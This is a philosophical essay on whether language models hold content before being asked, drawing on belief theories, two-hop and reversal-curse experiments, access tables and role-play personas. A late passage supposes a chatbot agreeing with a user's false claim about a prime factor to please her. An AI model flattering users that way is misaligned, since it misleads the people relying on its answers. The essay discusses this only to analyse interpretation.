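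A calm pupil who never learned the date of Elizabeth's death can still answer the question more easily than Kate, who had the belief but could barely produce it. He knows that James became king of England when Elizabeth died, and that James became king in 1603, but he has never put these facts together. When he reads the question, he does so at once and answers with confidence. So how easily someone answers does not show whether they held the content beforehand.

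### What the theories of belief make of unstored content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case for representationalists, which comes from Dennett and was also taken up by Jerry Fodor. A chess program contains many specific strategies that together make it bring its queen out early in almost every game. Nothing in the program has the content *get the queen out early* or would let anyone swiftly derive it. Most philosophers would not say that the program literally has a belief about its queen. The problem is that a human player could have a similar habit with no corresponding rule stored anywhere in his mind.

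A representationalist can deny that the player believes he should bring his queen out early. That is plausible if he is surprised when a friend points the habit out, but less so if he criticizes other players for keeping their queens back. If the representationalist then grants that a pattern of behavior can amount to a belief regardless of what the player has stored, representationalism risks becoming one of its rival theories.

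Dispositionalism is one of these rivals. In its traditional version, to believe that p is to be disposed to act as though p were the case, and on that version the chess program comes close to having a belief. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, requires more. Each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, a cluster of dispositions we tend to associate with it. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so in suitable circumstances, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprised at finding none, and concluding that there is something in the fridge. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and how close is enough depends on the context.

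On this account, the chess program matches the stereotype poorly. It moves its queen, but it does not assent to anything, feel surprise, or criticize another player's opening. Cynthia matches the stereotype for *fewer than 101 bottles* very well, whether or not she has stored that content. She matches the stereotype for *112 is not divisible by 3* only in part, because she would assert it after a short calculation but would not be surprised now to hear that it was false. Schwitzgebel accepts that people can be somewhere between believing and not believing. Someone who worked out a similar sum last week and has half forgotten it may be such a case.

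The account needs a way to tell when a missing reaction counts against a belief. Schwitzgebel imagines Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest. This doesn't count against the belief if Joe is stingy, has blacked out, or would set off a bomb by speaking. It is different if he knows his fridge is packed with Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer. Schwitzgebel regards ignorance of related facts, distraction and failure to reason correctly as weaker excuses, which leave it unclear what Joe believes. A conclusion someone has not yet drawn seems to belong with these weaker excuses, since a person who has yet to do a calculation isn't just withholding its result.

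Interpretationists also look at patterns of behavior, but they ask which beliefs an observer would have to attribute to make sense of it. For Dennett, a system believes that p if treating it as a rational agent with that belief captures a pattern in its behavior that would otherwise be hard to see. He accepts that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. An interpretationist can still deny that Cynthia believes anything about 112, because attributing the belief would lead us to predict that she won't try to divide 112 chairs equally among three rooms, when she might well try.

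### Is there a real difference between core and tacit belief?

Schwitzgebel thinks nothing supports the division into core and tacit beliefs. If Cynthia believes both that there's beer in the fridge and that there's Lucky Lager in the fridge, representationalists must hold that she stores the first and derives the second, or the reverse, or stores both, or derives both from something else she stores. But people ignore these differences when they talk about belief in everyday life, and cognitive scientists have found no evidence of a sharp division. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could test for one. Experimenters might compare how long people take to answer questions about beer and about Lucky Lager, but processing the words also takes time. They might look for activity in brain regions associated with inference, but those regions could be active for many other reasons.

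A representationalist's best reply is to treat stored beliefs as more like a map than a list of sentences. Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Elisabeth Camp, have argued that mental representations can be map-like. A map that places a mountain north of a river also represents the river as south of the mountain, and neither fact is the core one from which the other must be derived. Moving the mountain on the map also changes its distance from the coast and the way to the nearest oasis, without any inference. A picture of Cynthia's fridge could similarly represent the beer, the brand and the number of bottles together. There would then be no answer to which of her beliefs was the core one, and representationalism would not need one. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, likewise think that representationalism is stronger if it allows various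 storage formats.

One map can't easily represent two conflicting beliefs or leave open how many lakes there are east of the mountain. Maps may also represent too much. A map of 100 towns fixes the distances between all 4,950 pairs, but someone who has learned the map does not believe 4,950 propositions about distance. To find out how far one town is from another, she has to picture the map and estimate, much as she has to add the digits of 112. So maps may remove the need to separate core beliefs from tacit ones, but we still need Audi's distinction.

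A representationalist could also point out that a difference in storage should matter when beliefs change. Suppose Cynthia stores only *there's Lucky Lager in the fridge* and learns that Lucky Lager is really cider. Her belief that there is beer in the fridge should disappear, because she has lost a premise it depended on. If she stored the belief about beer as well, she might go on expecting beer for a while, as people do when they forget to follow through on a correction. This would be hard to test in Cynthia, because nobody knows exactly what she has stored, but it is easier in a neural network, because experimenters can choose what to train it on.

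### The work a conclusion takes

Chalmers suggests that a network's standing attitudes would be in its weights. He also proposes *thought logging*, which would record an AI system's propositional attitudes over time, such as its goal of winning a chess game and its judgment that a certain move will win. He notes that tacit beliefs may make a complete log impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably has a dispositional belief that *p or q* for every *q*. To keep the log finite, he says, it could record only occurrent attitudes or only the most significant ones, or it could use queries to find the attitudes that meet some criterion.

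Inferring *p or q* from *p* takes a single step, but the thinker has to understand *q* to take it. A child who believes that snow is white and has never heard of quarks does not believe that either snow is white or quarks have spin. For a language model, *q* might be longer than any prompt it can accept. Easy steps also add up, as in Mara's chains of inferences, so an account of belief has to consider the total work needed to get from what a thinker has stored to the conclusion.

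Querying a system can also make the log inaccurate. If someone asks a system whether 112 is divisible by 3, it may work out the answer only after being asked. The log would then record as a standing attitude something the question produced. To avoid this, whoever keeps the log needs to know how much the system computed after the question arrived.

This is possible for a language model, at least roughly. A forward pass takes the prompt through a fixed number of layers. In a model with 80 layers, information from the question goes through 80 rounds of processing before the first token of the answer appears. A longer prompt gives the model more to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds. Writing out steps adds rounds because each new token requires another forward pass.

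We can define "swiftly" by how much a model needs to write before it answers. For any content, let *k* be the smallest number of tokens the model must be allowed to write first in order to answer correctly and reliably. The content is swiftly derivable for that model if *k* is 0. To measure this, experimenters have to turn off any hidden reasoning that the system produces before its visible answer, and ask for answers of only a word or so, because a long answer would itself give the model more passes through the network.

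By this measure, the fact that 17 is the largest prime factor of 4,641 was not swiftly derivable for Model A, because Model A needed written steps to derive it. If no panic or other mask explains the failure, the natural description is that Model A was disposed to arrive at this content but did not yet hold it, even if it could factor numbers all along.

The measure is much less informative when a model succeeds. With *k* at 0, the model may have recalled a stored answer or computed a new one in a single pass. If it can add three digits in one pass, then 112 counts as swiftly derivable, and Schwitzgebel's counterexample applies to the model as it does to us. Success without written steps therefore does not establish that the content was a standing belief. It would help to know whether the model combined separate facts or the conclusion was already in its training data.

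### Joining two facts without writing anything down

Two-hop questions can test this. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model needs two facts: that Stevie Wonder sang it and who his mother was. Stevie Wonder is the bridge between them, and the question doesn't mention him. The calm pupil in the history test solved the same kind of problem, with James as the bridge.

Sohee Yang and colleagues studied such questions in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights. They tested whether the indirect description made a model recall the bridge internally (the first hop), and whether stronger recall made the model's answer more consistent with what it knew about the bridge (the second hop). For some types of question, they found evidence of both hops in more than 80 percent of prompts. Averaged over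 all types, the evidence was substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first hop, but not clearly better at the second.

A model could get such questions right without using the bridge if the song and the mother had appeared together in its training text. Later in 2024, Yang's group removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together, along with questions that models could answer by guessing. When the best models knew both single facts, they could combine them without written steps about 80 percent of the time if the bridge was a country, but only about 5 percent if it was a year. Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning.

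In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans used invented facts to control what models had learned. They fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts that could be combined, such as whom a fictional person had married and where the spouse was born. The models could answer questions about the combined facts when they wrote out steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance if the two facts had appeared only in separate training documents, but they could combine the facts if both appeared in one document or in the prompt. In a 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers reported that models could also succeed when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact from their original training.

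These results are a problem for measuring swiftness by logical distance. The invented facts were one easy step from their conclusion, and the models could recall each fact separately. A person who had learned both would probably see the connection as soon as someone asked. The fine-tuned models, however, could not swiftly derive the conclusion, so on the definition above they did not tacitly believe it. One plausible reason is that a model's layers run in a fixed order. The model has to identify the bridge before it reaches the layers that store the second fact, and it may do so too late.

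That failure is more severe in some language models than in others. Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that recent models were much better than older ones at combining real facts they already knew. Without writing out steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60 percent of his two-hop questions and about 34 percent of his three-hop questions. All the models he tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Two models that have stored the same facts can therefore differ in which conclusions are swiftly derivable.

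The experiment with invented facts also partly answers Schwitzgebel's doubt that anyone could test for a split between core and tacit beliefs. Balesni and his colleagues knew which facts they had put into the training documents and which conclusions they had left out. When a model reached one of these conclusions without writing anything first, it could not simply have memorized the conclusion during fine-tuning. That doesn't show that the model believed the conclusion before the question, because it might have combined the two facts only when asked. Audi's distinction is harder to test than the distinction between stored and unstored content, in both people and models.

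### From dispositions to wellbeing

Some philosophers use dispositions to support claims about more than what a model knows. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that certain AI systems may have lives that go well or badly for them. Their argument is about *language agents*, which combine a language model with a program and files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary language. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory and adds its observations to a "memory stream". The program uses a language model to rate the importance of the memories, select the relevant ones and plan the agent's day.

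One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked which activities they would like, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this behavior against Robert Stalnaker's account of desire and belief. On that account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. They suggest that the best candidate for a belief that p is a sentence with that content in the memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire that p is a sentence there beginning "You desire that". Given how the program uses these sentences, the agent has the dispositions the account requires.

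On desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, it is good for someone to get what she wants, so if the agent wants its party to succeed, a successful party is good for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have proved that any AI system has wellbeing, and they acknowledge that some accounts of belief and desire would block the argument. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes, for example, include dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a system that cannot have experiences would at most be a borderline believer, even if it behaved just as a believer would.

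The party alone does not establish that the agent had the desire. A simple script could have sent the same invitations on the same days, with prewritten replies. The difference is in what the agent would have done under other circumstances. If the café had closed, an agent that wanted the party would have looked for another place, while the script would have kept sending guests to the café. The argument therefore depends on dispositions that the agent never exercised in Smallville, and testing for them requires changing the circumstances and rerunning the simulation. A goal stored in the memory stream would not give the agent the right dispositions if the program would never select it.

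The agent must also have the dispositions now. The language model inside it is ready to pursue almost any goal that a prompt describes. If someone replaced the line about the party with one about stopping all parties, the same model would help plan that instead. If this readiness were enough for desire, the model would want both to have the party and to prevent it before anyone had written a backstory, and no outcome could satisfy both desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid this result by tying the desire to the sentence in the agent's memory, but they then need a version of Audi's distinction that applies to desires. The agent can want the party while busy with something else, whereas the language model on its own is only disposed to acquire that desire.

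## Content that appears under some prompts and not others

A model's replies can state a fact under one prompt, omit it under another, and contradict it under a third. This is a problem for asking whether the model held the fact before the question came up, because that assumes the model as a whole either had it or lacked it. Some philosophers, led by a problem about logic, prefer to say what information a thinker has for a particular task.

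### Logical omniscience

On Robert Stalnaker's possible-worlds view, a person's belief state is a set of possible worlds, and she believes p if p is true in every world in the set. If she believes p and p entails q, then q is also true in every world in the set, so she believes q too. She therefore believes everything that follows from her beliefs, as well as every necessary truth. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know all its theorems.

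Stalnaker's answer is partly that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, and partly that beliefs are fragmented. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that he thinks a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which guides her in different situations. The calm pupil in the history test may be an example. One of his belief states contains only worlds where James became king when Elizabeth died, whatever the year. The other contains only worlds where James became king in 1603, whatever happened to Elizabeth. Neither state alone settles when she died. She died in 1603 in every world that belongs to both, but the pupil has to combine the two states before he can use them to answer the question.

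### Access tables

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea into a way of describing any thinker with imperfect access to what she knows. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) starts with the example of phone books. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number, because they could look up whose number they had. An ordinary phone book contains the same information, but finding the name for a number means reading hundreds of pages.

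What a person remembers can also depend on the question. Jack has a neighbor, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans that he knows this but can't answer. We can't simply say that he believes Beatrice lives there or that he doesn't, because the first predicts that he will answer both questions and the second predicts that he will answer neither.

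Elga and Rayo's best-known example is a puzzle: is there an English word that ends in "mt"? Most people have to think about it, although they already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent someone who is stuck on a crossword version of the puzzle with an *access table*, which pairs each condition with the information available in it:

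| Condition | Accessible information |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | P₁, which makes it highly probable that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | P₂, which makes this improbable |
| Further conditions | The information accessible in each |

Each row contains a probability function over possible worlds. In condition c, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that row's function, P_c. In its simplest form, the expected utility of an action a is

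EU_c(a) = Σ P_c(w) × U(a, w)

where w ranges over possible worlds and U(a, w) is how good it would be to do a in w. If the table had only one row, this would be ordinary decision theory.

One alternative is to use a single set of probabilities and let the person be wrong about some logical truths. Elga and Rayo agree that she may be. If Watson has seconds to solve a very hard logic problem before a bomb goes off, it is reasonable for him to glance at a note with the answer. The standard theory makes this pointless, since it requires him to be certain of every logical truth already. But some mistakes are unreasonable, such as thinking "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny".

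So we might require her to respect only the obvious entailments, by never giving a sentence a higher probability than anything it obviously entails. Unfortunately, obvious steps form chains. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on, then her probabilities must satisfy

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and she has respected the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, which may be a theorem that took centuries to prove. With an access table, the theory can require her to respect each obvious entailment only in conditions where she is attending to the sentences involved. Her logical competence is then spread over the whole table, and no single row need contain all of it.

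Belief also depends on the whole table. Elga and Rayo borrow Schwitzgebel's idea of stereotypes, and hold that it is appropriate to say someone believes p if her table predicts enough of the dispositions we associate with believing p. Information in just *any* row can't count as belief, because the puzzled solver would then be confident both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. Requiring a belief to appear in *every* row would be too strict, since she would then not believe that "dreamt" is a word, though she plainly does.

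### A table for Model A

Model A, which can find the largest prime factor of 4,641 only when it may write out steps, might have the following table:

| Prompt | What the answer reflects about 4,641 |
|---|---|
| Name its largest prime factor, answer only | Nothing useful |
| Name its largest prime factor, with room for steps | 17 is its largest prime factor |
| Is it divisible by 17? Is it divisible by 19? | It is divisible by 17 but not by 19 |
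| 4,641 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 17. Name its largest prime factor | 17 is its largest prime factor |

The question about 19 is there because a model that says yes to everything would also say yes to 17.

Strictly, the row with written steps doesn't belong in the table, because Elga and Rayo count information as accessible only if it is immediately available. They treat thinking as a series of changes to the table. Each step brings new sentences to a person's attention, and what is obvious about those sentences then becomes available to her under other conditions. Model A might write that 4,641 is 3 × 1,547, then that 1,547 is 7 × 221, then that 221 is 13 × 17. Each line becomes part of the model's next input and so puts it under a new condition. The information available under the last condition was not accessible at the start.

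Someone who draws up such a table also has to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If every wording has its own row, so that "name the factor" and "give the factor" are separate, the table merely lists what the model did. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture most of a thinker's rational dispositions but coarse enough to describe them systematically. For a model, we could check this by trying new wordings. A row for "direct questions" is useful if it predicts how the model will respond to direct questions nobody has tried yet.

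### The reversal curse

Language models can have Jack's problem in an extreme form. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often failed on "B is A". They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and Llama on facts about invented people, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some facts the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after.

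The largest GPT-3 model completed 97 percent of the description-to-name facts and 50 percent of the name-to-description facts when the test question kept the order of the training sentences. When the question reversed the order, the model got almost none right and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Jack recognizes that he knows his neighbor's name, but the model's output on the reversed questions contained no trace of the facts.

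The researchers also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when asked for the famous child of these parents, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented people because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. A chatbot may also decline to answer questions about people who are not famous, but Llama models without chatbot training showed the same asymmetry.

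The most likely explanation is the way these models learn. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed…" adjusts the weights so that the name makes the film's title more probable, but it doesn't train the model to produce the name from the title. Roger Grosse and colleagues found supporting evidence in 2023. They estimated which training examples had most influenced a model's outputs, and found that examples mentioning the same two things in the opposite order had much less influence. Olga Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on reversed copies of the text, with names kept intact, could remove much of the difficulty.

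In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts stated in one direction and again found that it failed to reverse them. It reversed the same facts easily when they were in the prompt. Shen Nie and colleagues tested a different kind of model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Given a line of a famous Chinese poem, it was almost as good at supplying the line before as the line after, whereas GPT-4o was much better at supplying the line after. This suggests that the reversal curse comes from the training method rather than from neural networks in general.

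These experiments do not establish how large the asymmetry is in the leading models of 2026. Developers can reduce it by training on text that states facts in both directions. We would learn little from repeating the test with Tom Cruise, because people have discussed the example so often since 2023 that newer models have probably seen it in both directions.

On the possible-worlds view, "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director was Daphne Barrington" have the same content, so a model that gives one and not the other has the information but lacks access to it. An inferential-role theorist could say instead that the model never learned that Daphne directed the film, only that some words tend to follow others. The results with facts in the prompt count against one version of this suggestion, since they show that the models can read the relation in both directions. Still,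 the fine-tuned model might have learned very little about Daphne. Indirect questions would help test this, as they did with the implanted facts. If the model can give her name only when asked about the film's director, and can't use it for anything else, the case for held content is weak.

### Is the view too generous?

The right query can get almost any fact out of a library. If a system holds whatever it would produce under some condition, then a library holds everything in its books. Elga and Rayo can answer this objection for belief, because an access table predicts what someone will do only if she uses her information to pursue her goals, and a library has no goals. But their answer doesn't extend to held content in the modest sense, which doesn't require goals.

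The objection is stronger if we imagine a library like the one in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", which contains every possible book of a certain length. One book gives the largest prime factor of 4,641 as 17, and another, otherwise identical, gives it as 13. A visitor can get either book equally easily, but only by specifying it, so to get the right one he has to supply the answer himself.

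A natural reply is that a condition must not supply the answer. We can measure how much a prompt supplies by counting the possibilities it leaves open. Picking one answer out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a prompt narrows these to four, it has supplied 8 bits, and a model that then reliably picks the right one has supplied the other 2. In Borges's library, the visitor supplies all the information. In the last row of Model A's table, the prompt supplies the whole factorization, and the model only has to find the largest number in a list.

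Elga and Rayo's own example is less clear-cut. They say that both crossword solvers have access to the fact about "dreamt" when asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt". But the question contains the word, so anyone who can read can see how it ends. The solver contributes only the knowledge that "dreamt" is a word. Someone who had never met the word couldn't contribute that, and someone who had would say no to "slomt", but it is still much less than coming up with "dreamt" unaided.

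It is often hard to tell from reading a prompt how much of the answer it gives a language model. Testing the same prompt on a control model, one known to lack the capability, can help. If the control model answers as well as the original, the prompt may be supplying most of the answer.

An ordinary library passes this test. A reader can look up Elizabeth I in the catalog and find the year of her death without already knowing it. It seems right that the library holds this information. But the information isn't connected the way beliefs are, since correcting the date in one book doesn't change it in the others. So the requirement that the condition not supply the answer excludes Borges's library, but meeting it doesn't show that something is a belief.

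It also does not show that the answer existed before the question, as Elga and Rayo accept. They borrow Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and may not care whether the shop keeps it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. Elga and Rayo can ignore the difference because access tables are for predicting what people do, but the question here is whether the model already held the bakery's budget or produced it when someone asked.

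Another objection is that even a single row can credit a person with seeing too much. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang object that the problem of chains returns inside each row. Suppose a logic student is attending to three formulas. She can see that the first entails the second and that the second entails the third, but not that the first entails the third. The probabilities in her row must respect the two entailments she sees and, because they are coherent, the one she misses. The table therefore wrongly predicts that she will see all three. Zeynep Soysal makes a similar point about chess players and mathematicians, who can have all the rules and the whole position in view and still miss what follows.

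In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz gives the example of making a bad chess move that allows checkmate, even though he already knew that the bishop could move there and that each of his replies would lose. He thinks that people can usually combine two or three such facts but fail with seven or eight, and that existing fragmentation models don't account for this. He suggests that the difficulty is getting information out of a large store in the format the task needs, since the information may be poorly indexed or too hard to convert.

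*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops this kind of explanation from a machine that Stalnaker describes. The machine takes two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together these results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine has no output that tracks this. If a component C takes the results from A and B and signals "odd" when exactly one of the numbers is odd, the machine can act on the information. Without C, the machine lacks a part that combines what A and B register, but it doesn't have two conflicting pictures of the world, as a fragmented thinker might.

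This seems to describe many failures in language models better than fragmentation does. The models in the two-hop experiments, for example, may have lacked a way to combine the two invented facts in a single forward pass, even if they didn't keep them in separate belief states. An access table can record such a failure, but explaining it requires an account of how the model processes its input.

### One model, several characters

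A model can also give contradictory answers to different prompts. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police lineups, but who helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. Another witness might pick clean-shaven men and describe a bearded one. Both are confused, but in different ways, and Elga and Rayo's access tables show the difference.

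A chatbot can produce more striking contradictions. It writes that the Earth is round when prompted to answer as an astronomer, but when prompted to answer as a member of a flat-Earth society, it writes that the Earth is flat and defends the claim throughout the conversation. There are at least three ways to understand this.

We could treat it as **fragmented belief**, with one row for each character. But the comparison with the witness is poor, because nothing in her sketches suggests that she has access to the bearded face while she draws them. The flat-Earth character, by contrast, may show in many ways that the correct information is available, such as by anticipating the astronomer's objections and avoiding damaging admissions. A prompt can also describe any character, so the table would need an enormous number of rows and would explain very little.

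Suppose a prompt asks for a character who gets everything wrong, and the model then answers 100 questions with four options each. A system that knew nothing and guessed would get about 25 right, and its chance of getting none right would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. So if the character misses every question, the model is almost certainly using the right answers to avoid them, unless the questions happen to have very tempting wrong options. The character's wrong answers are then evidence that the model holds the relevant content.

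On another reading, the model is engaged in **role-play without belief**. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot produces what some character would plausibly say, whether that character is the helpful assistant or the flat-Earther. In their view, there is no authentic voice beneath these characters that expresses the model's own beliefs.

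They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier replies equally well. So, at least in the simplest version, where the model has not written the object down in hidden notes, it need not have had one object in mind all along. The character it plays would have a particular object in mind when saying so, but the system has not yet settled on one.

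The same test gives a different result for ordinary facts. Whether the model plays a pirate, a professor or a bored teenager, it says that the capital of France is Paris. Something the characters share explains this, and the obvious candidate is information in the weights. Shanahan and his colleagues can accept that the model encodes this information and still deny that it believes anything. Their view therefore allows that the model holds content in the modest sense, but implies that we shouldn't infer that content from what any one character says.

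Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests looking for **different bearers of belief**. He introduces the term "quasi-belief" to set aside whether a language model has real beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we can make sense of its behavior by treating it as believing that thing. Interpretivists say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only as a stipulated definition of quasi-belief. The quasi-beliefs might belong to the model as a whole or to something narrower, such as the instance of the model that takes part in one conversation. If they belong to the instance, an astronomer in one conversation and a flat-Earther in another disagree as two people would, without any one system contradicting itself.

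This works well for separate conversations, but one conversation can contain both characters. If a user asks the flat-Earther to drop the act and the next reply says that the Earth is round, either a new bearer has taken over or the same one was pretending before. Pretending seems the more natural explanation if the character had access to the truth throughout. A model that had come to treat the false claim as true, as some of the models with implanted facts did, would be more likely to stick to it after being asked to drop the act.

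What it means to hold a content before a question is asked also depends on whether the holder is the model, an instance or a character. An instance that begins with a conversation can't have believed anything the day before, but the weights might give it a standing quasi-belief about the capital of France from the start, before it has said anything about France. The model, rather than any of the characters, holds this content between conversations.

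### Are the answers stable enough?

All three readings assume that a model's behavior has patterns, but these may not be steady enough to support talk of belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence, partly from probes, that language models have internal representations of the world. Probes are small classifiers that read information out of a model's activations. But they hold that belief and desire also require robust dispositions to act. For a language model, this means that its outputs must be stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals.

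They think models' behavior in games suggests the rich plans of action that beliefs and desires involve, but they don't consider the data decisive. They treat questions about representation as mainly about the language model, and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot that developers build from it. This fits the contrast between stable information in the weights and characters that come and go. A model could hold a good deal of content even if no chatbot built on it had settled goals.

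"Stable" can mean several things, however. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how researchers measure a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. If 95 of 100 answers to "Who directed *Fight Club*?" name David Fincher, they infer a confidence of about 95 percent in that answer, and if only 40 name him while the rest name Sofia Coppola or Quentin Tarantino, about 40 percent. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or look at the probability it assigns to the word "True" after the claim that Fincher directed the film.

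In Elga and Rayo's terms, each of these methods is a different condition, and they may not agree. Even if a model gives the same answer in 100 samples of one prompt, it may give a different answer when the prompt is reworded. GPT-3 could reliably complete a fact about Daphne Barrington in one direction but never in the other. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. They warn that the usual methods may fail to track these degrees of confidence even if they exist. They cite the worry, which some of the researchers share, that a model could give well-calibrated answers just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

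Chalmers requires less stability. He argues that a core of consistency is enough for us to interpret a model, and that a model may have many quasi-beliefs while lacking them in areas where its answers are too inconsistent. This seems right for particular contents. If a model's opinion of a novel changes with every prompt, that is no reason to doubt that it holds the content that Paris is the capital of France. Having a mind may depend on overall coherence, but whether a model holds one fact depends more on its answers about that fact.

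Even perfectly stable behavior might not settle what a model believes, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can often explain the same behavior. Suppose a user remarks that the largest prime factor of 4,641 is surely 13, and the chatbot agrees. It may have accepted that the factor is 13 and aim to be accurate, or it may have the information that the factor is 17 and aim to please. A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that this kind of problem is general. Drawing on W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, it holds that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on a good interpretation equally well. Chalmers's thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices, and there might be no unique list of attitudes for it to record. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism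 or find constraints strict enough to pick out one interpretation.

Changing the prompt can help us choose between some of these rival explanations. If another user says that the factor is surely 11 and the chatbot agrees with her too, the desire to please becomes a more likely explanation. If the chatbot then uses 17 correctly in a calculation where nobody has expressed an opinion, that explanation becomes more likely still. Quine and Davidson would reply that other pairs of beliefs and desires will always fit the new evidence, and perhaps they will. But these pairs soon become strange. For instance, the chatbot might have to lack any information about 17 and yet want, for no reason, to behave in every calculation as if it had some. People's beliefs can be reinterpreted in the same way, and we don't usually conclude that nobody knows what anyone else believes.

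## When a model counts as able to do something

Before Model A wrote out any steps, it probably did not hold the content that 17 is the largest prime factor of 4,641, but it may already have been able to factor the number. Whether it had that ability depends on what an ability is, a question philosophers have mostly asked about people.

### Trying and succeeding

Their best-known answer is the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives in roughly this form:

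S has the ability to do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to.

Clara plays the piano well, and her brother Tom never learned. Neither is playing now, but if they both tried to play a waltz, Clara would succeed and Tom would not. The analysis gets many everyday cases like this right, but it also has counterexamples, some where it wrongly implies an ability and others where it wrongly rules one out.

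Keith Lehrer imagined a man who is offered a bowl of candy but can't bring himself to touch the small red sugar balls in it, because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional is true of him, since he would take one if he chose to, yet he is unable to take one. In the opposite case, a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, but she presumably had the ability.

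Romy Jaster's theory accounts for the golfer better. In a simplified version, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to, so a single miss or lucky success hardly matters. Alfred Mele grants that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a thin sense, but she had no control over the result. Model B, which names 17 in 3 of 1,000 samples, looks more like the die roller than the golfer.

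If Clara is on a train with no piano, she can't play, and neither can Tom, but she still knows how to play and he doesn't. Philosophers say she has the *general* ability to play but lacks the *specific* ability, which also requires the means and the opportunity. Similarly, Model A may have a general ability but lack the specific ability when given a plain prompt.

The comparison relies on our knowing what equipment people ordinarily use to play the piano. Tom could get a waltz out of a player piano, which works from a roll of punched paper, but nobody would say that he can play. For a language model, it is much less obvious which conditions are like an ordinary piano and which are like the roll of paper.

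### Masks and finks

Abilities resemble dispositions such as fragility. A glass may be fragile even if it stays in a cupboard forever, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an object does not seem to need to do anything to have a disposition. On a simple conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

C. B. Martin argued against this kind of analysis in 1994. A live wire is disposed to pass current to any conductor that touches it. Martin imagined attaching an "electro-fink", a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly cuts the power. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but no current would flow if something did. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact, so that current would flow if something touched the wire even though it is dead until then. Schrenk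 (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, takes Martin to have shown that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

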